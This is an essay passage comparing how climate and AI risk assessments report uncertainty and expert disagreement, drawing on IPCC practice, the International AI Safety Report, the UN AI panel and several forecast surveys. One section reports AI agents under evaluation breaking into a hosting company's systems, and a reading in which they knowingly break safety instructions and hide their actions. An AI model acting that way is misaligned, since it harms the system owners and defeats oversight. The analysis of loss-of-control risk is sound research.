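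Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) proposes a solution that does not require a probability. Scientists can weaken a statement until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt, for example by saying that an outcome is consistent with what they know or that it follows from certain assumptions. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells policymakers which consequences of each option are possible and which are ruled out, and adds that the list may be incomplete. Elected decision-makers then choose how much risk to take.

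His real-world model is the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty. As he reads it, authors who cannot agree on a probability should give a range or, failing that, an order of magnitude.

Douglas objects that even a statement of uncertainty can be inaccurate, and that scientists make a moral judgment when they decide it is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening the statement until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns.

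A weak statement can be surprisingly useful. Suppose the authors can say only that the chance of disaster is between 1% and 30%. Whether that is enough depends on how much the reader could lose:

| Loss that 1 unit of protection would prevent | Protection pays above | Decision if the chance is 1% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Don't protect |
| 50 | 2% | Unclear |
| 200 | 0.5% | Protect |

Only the reader with 50 units at stake needs a more precise figure.

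But a weaker statement settles fewer decisions. "A disaster is possible" would help none of these readers, because it is true whether the chance is 30% or one in a million. Scientists also cannot list every outcome consistent with what they know, so they have to choose which ones are worth mentioning.

Advisers often cannot choose the form in which they report, either. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that such practical constraints make value judgments unavoidable. On the IPCC's likelihood scale, for example, a team that puts a risk at 8%, but thinks it could be 12%, has to choose between "very unlikely" (up to 10%) and "unlikely". The evidence alone cannot settle this, because the choice depends on which mistake the team would rather risk. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) likewise argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method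 can resolve all such trade-offs. Betz shows that advisers can make their value judgments much smaller, but not that they can avoid them.

### The case for caution

One good reason for an assessment body to be slow to raise an alarm is that its readers have different politics. Someone who fears costly regulation more than climate change could reasonably reject a finding that met only a low standard of evidence. John (2016) argues in *From Social Values to P‐Values* that the IPCC's standards are so high that people's political commitments give them no such reason to reject its findings. That is a strong argument for trusting what the IPCC reports, but not for dismissing the risks it leaves out, because a higher standard of evidence also excludes more real dangers.

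Warnings about unlikely disasters also tend to look wrong afterwards, even when they were justified. If 100 towns each face the 3.9% risk and all buy protection, they spend 100 units and prevent 195 units of damage on average. But about 96 of the towns will never need the protection, and their residents may be less willing to listen to the next warning.

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University worry that failed predictions have damaged trust in climate science, and Fischbeck compared the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf. They collected 79 predictions of climate-related catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the catastrophe, according to the university's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty, and these tended to produce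 more search results online.

However, a count of failed predictions cannot show that they caused anyone to lose trust. The collection is also a poor guide to scientific assessments, since it includes repeated, confident predictions by public figures such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for other people. The study is a good argument against confidently predicting the date of a catastrophe, but a weak one against reporting a 4% risk, because a forecaster who gives a disaster a 4% chance expects it not to happen.

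Another reason for caution is that a number can look much more precise than it is. The 3.9% average is given to a tenth of a percentage point, but it depends heavily on one expert's estimate, and a planner who sees only the average can't know that. If the tenth expert had said 10% instead of 30%, the average would have been 1.9%, and protection would no longer have been worth buying.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

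Authors may also prefer a single firm figure because they expect readers to distrust anything less definite. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Their average trust scores were:

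| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to either score, but the vague sentence lowered both. In a second experiment, the sentence again reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

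Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics. They found that giving a range might slightly reduce trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. These are average effects, and individual reactions differ. In older studies described in the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

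These results are more encouraging for authors who can give a range than for those who cannot, because the vague sentence resembles the IPCC's 2007 warning that a larger rise in sea level was possible. These experiments tested statistics about the past and present, so readers might react differently to a forecast for 2100.

Explaining the uncertainty may work better than a bare warning. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a study in which college students trusted cancer researchers more when the researchers pointed out the limitations of their work. When the study was repeated with people in shopping malls, disclosing the limitations raised the credibility of the journalists but not of the scientists.

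Open disagreement is riskier. Gretton and Mastroianni report that people who read conflicting claims about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent ones. This is some evidence in favor of scientists presenting a shared position.

But admitting uncertainty may help later, when estimates are revised. Gretton and Mastroianni also describe an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which participants learned that a COVID-19 vaccine was less effective than a government representative had first told them. Trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less when the first message had admitted uncertainty. This matters for the IPCC because it revises its projections in every assessment.

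### What an assessment owes its readers when it has no number

An assessment should need strong evidence to state a conclusion as fact, and the standard should be the same whether the conclusion is alarming or reassuring. It should need much less evidence to report that a danger is possible, because some readers have so much to lose that they should act on even a small chance of it.

Brysse and colleagues suggest that refusing to give any estimate might be "the ultimate version of under-prediction". That is too harsh on scientists who do not know the answer, but a planner has to use some probability, and one who finds no number may well use zero. The assessment should therefore say that the estimate is missing in the place where the number would have gone. In 2007 the IPCC could have moved its caveat about accelerating ice flow into the sea-level table, as a row that read "size unknown; adds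 0.1 to 0.2 m to the upper figures if it grows with temperature".

Readers also need to know why an assessment gives no number for a risk. If nobody knows how to calculate the risk, readers may have to wait for more research. If several teams have calculated it and disagree, the assessment should print their estimates and explain why they differ.

Authors who cannot agree on a probability may still agree that it is above or below a threshold. All ten experts in the example put the chance of disaster between 0.5% and 50%. They could say so unanimously, which would be enough for the readers with 200 or 2 units at stake. At the 2% threshold they split nine to one, and the planner with 50 units at stake needs to know about that split and why the tenth expert disagrees.

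## How do the international reports on AI risk handle disagreement?

Two international groups now review the evidence on AI for governments, and neither needs governments to approve its text. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks, such as writing text or computer code. The other, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

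### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The UK government announced the series at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in January 2025. Later that year Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote that a single annual report could not keep up with the field. The team therefore added two shorter updates in the autumn. The first, part of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management.

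The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 and had more than 30 writers. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then three groups commented on a combined draft: senior advisers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The senior advisers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, to Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such forecasts. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", whereas IPCC authors have to answer every comment in writing.

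The 2026 edition's list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. A US Commerce Department official sat on the panel in 2024, according to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024).

### Who settles a dispute

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for handling disagreement. The Chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. The Chair and the secretariat first try to reach consensus among the Expert Advisory Panel, and if they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

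Under the rules, only the people governments nominated, some of whom are civil servants, have this right. The writers and senior advisers do not. A scientist on the writing team who thinks the text understates a danger must therefore persuade colleagues or the Chair, much as an IPCC author has to persuade the chapter team.

The UK government wrote these procedures for the first report and planned to review them before later ones. Its overview page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), was updated in July 2025, during work on the second edition, and still described the option of noting dissent.

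Formal dissent takes up very little space in the reports. The interim report has a one-page section called "Differing views", but the 2026 edition's table of contents lists no such section.

That is weak evidence of agreement, because writers can resolve an objection by changing the text, and then no footnote records it. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the advisory panel, said in Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025) that Irish experts had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts, and that the team dealt with this in later versions.

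### How the editions describe two disputes

The reports present most of the disagreement in the main text and attribute it to experts in general. The two disputes that matter most for tail risk are over how fast AI will improve and whether people could lose control of it.

The 2024 *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* said that experts variously thought slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress possible, according to the key points reprinted by Digital Scholarship. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues similarly consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. They also include four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which range from stagnation to acceleration, and forecasts they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. Critics of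 the IPCC had long asked it to make more use of expert forecasts like these. But these forecasts cover what AI will be able to do, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

The January 2025 edition defined loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It reported that some experts gave credence to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and that opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly".

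Readers learn from this that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view. Opinion varies greatly if nine experts put a disaster at 1% and a tenth at 30%, as in the earlier example, and also if five say 1% and five say 30%, but the average is 3.9% in the first case and 15.5% in the second. Seoighe gave Silicon Republic a little more detail, saying that some people thought loss of control could come fairly soon, while others thought it could be decades away.

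The executive summary of the 2026 edition says less about this disagreement. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks but are improving in relevant areas. They do not mention the range of opinion on how likely loss of control is, though they do set out both sides of the argument among economists about jobs.

### The UN's panel of forty

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two come from any one country. In March they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

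The Panel's job is to review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year, without recommending policies. It may also publish short briefs on urgent subjects. Military uses are outside its mandate.

The General Assembly wanted the Panel's findings for a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which left the members about three months. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published the result as a preliminary report on 1 July. It planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

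The Panel is supposed to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists. In a disclaimer, the members describe the preliminary report as a "broad consensus" and add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They also call their agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

Such disclaimers are common in documents with many authors. A Carnegie Endowment paper on international AI assessments (2024) carries a similar one, and the 2026 Safety Report does not necessarily represent the views of even its Chair, who had the final say on its wording. A disclaimer protects members from being credited with views they do not hold, but it doesn't show which findings they disputed.

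In describing its process, the Panel gives the number of meetings but does not explain how members weighed evidence or settled disputes. It also used no likelihood scale or confidence ratings.

How well they reported disagreement depends on the subject. On the economy they did it in detail:

- Cautious forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years.
- Middling ones have the economy 5 to 7% larger over the same period.
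- In one scenario of full automation, output grows tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave the median from a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, and noted that the experts disagreed mostly about how the labour market would absorb AI, not about how fast AI would advance. It also cited both a study that found falling employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI and Danish research that found almost no effect.

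The Panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as they gain more agency, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It gave no probability or range of expert opinion for this risk. Loss of control is also not among the seven areas where the Panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions, although it presented those only as examples.

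The Panel described a sequence of possible developments that ends with self-improving AI and "exponential acceleration". It mentioned that shortages of energy and good data could hold progress back but, unlike the Safety Report five months earlier, it did not present a plateau in progress as a separate possibility.

### The September brief on AI agents

On 21 September 2026, the Panel published its first brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the United Nations press release, summarises the findings. According to Bengio, researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue it and operated where nothing prevented it from doing so. He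 said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

The brief is more open about uncertainty than the July report. The Panel gave two readings of the incident. The default is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The more worrying reading is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but also refused to treat uncertainty about this as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

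In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The brief defines loss of control more broadly, so it does not simply contradict them. Its definition covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, while the Safety Report's scenarios also require that nobody has a clear way to regain control. People stopped the agents in this incident, so it does not meet the Safety Report's definition. A minister who reads both documents could easily miss the change in definition and conclude that experts had reversed their view within seven months.

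The two groups are not independent either. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the 2026 Safety Report and sit on the UN Panel, and the Panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. When both groups express concern about loss of control, that is weaker evidence than the same concern from two independent groups.

### How the procedures compare with the IPCC's

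| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government approval** | Governments approve the summary line by line | None. Government nominees comment, and the Chair decides | None. Governments appoint the members |
| **Length of cycle** | Six to seven years | About a year, with updates | One year, with briefs |
| **Calibrated language** | Fixed scales for likelihood and confidence | The procedures require no fixed scale | No scale or confidence ratings |
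| **Route for dissent** | Governments can have objections recorded, and lead authors must record valid views they cannot reconcile | Advisory panel members can add a footnote or an appendix entry | No published route |

Without line-by-line approval, a government cannot hold up a sentence it dislikes. It also cannot use that process to catch an error, as India did in 2007 when its comments helped keep the mistaken date for Himalayan glaciers out of an IPCC summary. Governments still have some influence, because they nominate the Safety Report's advisers and the UN considered their nominations when it chose the Panel. But the UN states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

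The short cycles are unavoidable. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over a year, that multiplies the length by between

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

The 2026 Safety Report used evidence from before December 2025, when agents could reliably do some tasks that take a programmer half an hour. On this trend, the half-hour figure was several times too low within a year. Even at the slower rate, the length of tasks agents can do would grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC cycle.

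Faster reports leave less time for review, though. IPCC authors dealt with tens of thousands of comments on a single volume. The UN Panel wrote its whole report in three months and left wider consultation for later.

The lack of calibrated language is harder to excuse, since a scale takes no longer to use than vague words. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI will "likely" automate many cognitive tasks and that a dramatic acceleration is "plausible". "Likely" has a fixed meaning in an IPCC report, but readers of the Safety Report's summary have to guess what it means. The AI groups might be unable to defend a probability for loss of control, but they could then rate only the evidence and the degree of agreement, as IPCC authors do.

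### Too smooth, too alarming or too slow

A week after the UN report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They accused the Panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" when its mandate was to document disagreement. They thought that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions were bound to disagree, and that the Panel's value lay in making this visible. They also objected that the Panel had emphasised frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and catastrophic risk, and had covered the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause much less thoroughly. They noted that these priorities match the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members.

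The first criticism holds for loss of control but not for the economy, where the Panel showed the disagreement clearly. Tucker and colleagues also misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The Panel wrote that no member is expected to endorse every point, so some members may do so.

The complaint about emphasis in the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is weaker if judged by how much space each topic gets. Of the report's eight main findings, three concern the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies or unequal access to it, one concerns human rights, and one concerns autonomous agents. The Panel also wrote at length about children, neglected languages and online abuse of women. However, the page that introduces the report presents its central warning as being that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, so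 a reader who stops there will get the impression that the critics describe. The critics' underlying point also stands, because the Panel wrote that it had focused on some of the "most pressing" opportunities and risks but did not explain how it had chosen them.

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish what it counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, to present competing views with the basis for each, and to adopt calibrated language. These changes would help whichever way the Panel is wrong. (Virginia Dignum, one of the five, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the Panel.)

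Other criticisms suggest that the reports are too mild. One is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's complaint about their own annual schedule, because an edition that lags behind the technology will describe weaker systems than those in use. The Irish objection was that the Safety Report's drafts covered too little of a different kind of harm, harm to people's rights. The 2026 edition moved further from that concern by narrowing its scope to risks at the frontier of AI. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, partly because its writers expected the UN Panel to cover broader effects. Unlike the Panel, they explained their choice of scope.

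### Dissenting footnotes and two-thirds votes

Before the General Assembly settled the Panel's design, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a different one with an explicit procedure for disagreement in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would draft the annual report, drawing on the work of four specialist groups, and a council of 40 member states would review it. Any state could add a footnote with a dissenting opinion. The council could also change the wording if two-thirds of its members agreed, and it would approve the whole report by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds vote if not.

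*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) acknowledges that this differs from the IPCC's practice. It defends the difference on the grounds that an AI panel would cover a broader range of issues than any traditional scientific panel, and that the General Assembly already decides its most important questions by a two-thirds majority. Letting states amend the text was meant to encourage political support.

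With 40 states voting, an amendment would need 27 votes, so no single government could block one. In the IPCC's 2021 dispute over the word "unequivocal", supporters of the word had to compromise with Saudi Arabia. Under the Oxford rules, they might have won a vote, leaving opponents to write a footnote.

The same rule could let twenty-seven governments soften a warning over the objections of the experts who drafted it. The experts would have no formal way to record their dissent, because the proposed footnotes are for states.

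The General Assembly instead appointed 40 individual experts and gave governments no vote on the text. This prevents governments from rewriting the findings, but it also eliminated the footnotes that recorded disagreement. The Panel could let its own members record their disagreements in footnotes without involving governments. Readers could then see, for example, how many of the 40 consider a severe loss of control unlikely, and why.

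## Do the lessons from climate assessment apply to AI risk reports?

The problem that carries over most directly from climate assessments to AI risk reports is that their estimates leave out what nobody can quantify. In 2007 the IPCC gave figures for the processes it could model but only a sentence on accelerating ice flow. In July 2026 the UN Panel gave figures for AI's effect on the economy but none for the chance of losing control of it. Both reports quantified the effects that were best understood and only described the one that could do the most damage.

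The consequences differ, though, because the IPCC printed a total and the AI reports do not. Readers of the IPCC report mistook the top of its range for an upper limit. A reader of the AI reports who needs a number will use zero or the last figure they saw in the news, which could be far too low or far too high. Some omissions can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. For example, nobody can quantify how governments would react to a first serious accident, and a strong reaction might prevent a worse one.

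### The other mechanisms

Dropping minority views could do more harm in AI reports, because there is more disagreement to lose. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel, LEAP for short, that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Suppose a report gives a range that reflects a typical expert's uncertainty and ignores the disagreement. It captures half the variance, and since the width of a range grows with the square root of the variance, the range is only

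√0.5 ≈ 0.71

times as wide as it should be. That is range narrowing.

Anchoring is weaker in AI risk reports than in climate assessments because no estimate of catastrophic AI risk has the standing that 1.5 to 4.5°C once had for climate sensitivity. But it does seem to affect forecasts of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster improvement since 2024 would last. Todd often set forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

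The most powerful critics of climate assessments wanted reassurance, so fear of attack pushed estimates in one direction, if it pushed them at all. AI assessors face complaints from both sides. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, reports that Ireland's representative dissented from the 2024 interim Safety Report because its general tone was "excessively negative". Companies can gain from reassurance, which helps them avoid regulation, but also from warnings that their next model could be dangerous, which advertise how capable it is. Researchers who study catastrophes may find funding easier to get when people are worried. It is hard to predict which way these pressures would bias a report.

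Personal reticence is also less of a problem in AI. Hansen could not name one glaciologist who publicly shared his fears about sea level. In contrast, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Many other AI experts have also voiced concern, though less prominent researchers may still keep quiet.

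Government approval cannot soften the text of either AI report, because neither goes through it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate scientists disagree about how fast ice will move, but they agree on most of the physics. They can divide sea-level rise into its parts, measure each one and see which projection was wrong, as Törnqvist and colleagues did with the IPCC's 1996 figures. No comparable model connects an AI system's capabilities to the number of people it might kill. An expert has to judge what future systems will be capable of, who will use them, whether safeguards will hold and how governments will respond, and then combine those judgments into one probability.

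The answers differ enormously. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, an exercise from 2023, researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and put it at 0.12%. That is a factor of about 167. The ice-sheet experts' 5th and 95th percentiles for sea-level rise by 2100, with 5°C of warming, differ by a factor of four. (Probabilities and metres are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is still striking.)

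AI developers also hold much of the evidence. IPCC authors could read the satellite measurements that discredited the old ice-sheet models because glaciologists had published them. Pouget and colleagues point out that much of the latest information on what AI systems can do and how people use them belongs to private companies, and that the interim Safety Report had no means of including confidential data. They suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect such data and remove sensitive details before passing it on. Assessors would then know more, but readers could not check the evidence, and companies could still choose what to share.

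### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

AI capabilities change so fast that forecasts made in 2025 already have a track record. Todd compared a number of them with the results:

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
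| AI completes software tasks of 3 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take several years.

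Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen months. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid development, at 70 to 90% of its pace.

This is better evidence of directional bias than most of the climate record, but it covers only one short period. The misses are not independent, since a single wrong assumption about the trend would make the forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Judgments of the IPCC's 2001 temperature projections changed twice as researchers added a few more years of data, and judgments of these AI forecasts could also change if progress slows.

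Most of these forecasters underestimated what happened even though they did not have to agree on a text, which is evidence against consensus as the explanation.

### Faster progress and the chance of catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI's abilities must have underestimated its dangers too. The latest LEAP survey to cover catastrophe shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities:

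| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

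Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that these are the only two paths and an expert gives the rapid one a 25% chance. The risk by 2050 is

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

If fast progress persuades the expert that the rapid path has a 75% chance, the risk becomes

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 1% = 4%

So the surprise is a good reason to raise the estimate, in this case from 2% to 4%. But benchmark scores only help to show which path we are on, not whether 5% and 1% were the right figures for each path. If the true figures were 0.5% and 0.1%, the risk would be 0.4% even with a 75% chance of rapid progress, and the original 2% estimate would have been five times too high. If they were 50% and 10%, it would have been far too low.

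The panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, but others disagreed.

Forecasters also predicted some of AI's effects more accurately than its abilities. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This shows that AI's abilities can advance faster than its effects, but it is only modestly reassuring, because a catastrophe might not require AI to spread through the whole economy first.

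### What a single figure hides

The most widely cited estimate of extreme AI risk comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One question was about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median estimate of 5% and an average of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

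The median hides how worried the upper half was. Since the lower half gave answers of 5% or less, the upper half must have averaged at least

(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 27.4%

The average estimate was 16.2%, but at least half of the researchers gave 5% or less. In IPCC language, 5% would be "very unlikely" and 16.2% "unlikely", so an author could use either phrase to describe the same survey. The Safety Report's statement that opinion "varies greatly" is accurate but gives neither figure.

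Newer surveys do not settle the matter, partly because they ask about different things:

| Who answered | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, average 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, beforehand | Almost the same question | Median about 50%, average 50.5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people die by 2100 | Median 5% |
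| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce the risk | More than 10% for each of 18 risks |

The Harvard audience chose to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. Expert surveys also have selection problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, so a broad survey includes people who have barely considered the question. Many safety specialists probably chose the field because they were already worried, so a survey of them has the opposite problem.

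The bottom row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers ran it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

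1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

If a single event would count as all 18 risks, the overall chance could be little more than 10%. The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI-driven event by 2031 with only 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage, at no more than about one in four. The two panels may therefore disagree greatly or hardly at all, depending on how much the 18 risks overlap.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the same study's finding as a 20% chance that, within five years, AI will either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". This summary omits that a purely financial loss could also qualify.

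*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models the 2023 question. Their answer lies between the researchers' median and average, but it does not resolve the disagreement. The models learned from what people have written about AI, so their answer is not independent evidence.

### What the remedies would cost

The easiest remedy is to state what a report leaves out beside the finding it affects. When the Safety Report says that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, it could also list the tests that were not seen and the newer models that were not covered. This would take a few sentences. Readers may still overlook them, as many did with a caveat in the heading of the 2007 sea-level table. A long list of unknowns could also frighten some readers and lead others to dismiss the whole report.

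Assessors could follow the IPCC's 2021 method and publish a separate low-confidence range, from the lowest to the highest figure that any credible method gives. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, LEAP's two scenarios give 1% and 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute also publishes forecasts from four leading AI models, which run from 1.5% to 7.5%. The combined range is therefore 1% to 7.5%. A planner whose protection is worth its cost at any risk above 0.5% could use this range to decide to buy it, but the range would not help a planner whose threshold is 2%, because the risk could be above or below that.

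The range is also less certain than it looks. LEAP's figures are medians, so the range excludes the experts who gave much higher or lower answers, and its endpoints depend on who decides which methods are credible. Every figure in it is a judgment by a person or a machine, whereas the IPCC could trace its ice-cliff figures to a physical model that other scientists could test.

Publishing individual judgments beside the agreed text would show how much the members disagree. Before discussing a precisely defined loss of control, each of the UN Panel's 40 members could write down a probability for it or answer "I don't know." The Panel could then publish all 40 answers without names. The Forecasting Research Institute already does something similar with its four AI models, so readers can see that one of the forecasts behind the 6% median for 2050 was 1.5%.

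However, not all the members are specialists in AI safety, and appearing in a UN report would give their guesses more authority. Newspapers would probably lead with the highest guess. Publishing each member's name with their guess would let readers judge the member's expertise, but would also expose members to pressure from governments and employers. Test questions like those in Cooke's method could show which members are better calibrated, though only for short-term forecasts.

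Past editions are easier to score for AI than for sea level because many AI forecasts can be checked within a year or two. But scoring requires forecasts that could turn out wrong. The 2026 Safety Report calls a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible, so almost any outcome would fit. If it gave each a probability, later editions could score the forecast.

Scores for capability would not test the link between capability and harm, but forecasts of smaller harms would help to test it. The FBI reported almost $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert expects losses of $35 billion in 2028 if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly. By 2029 an assessor could check whether losses had risen with AI progress as expected.

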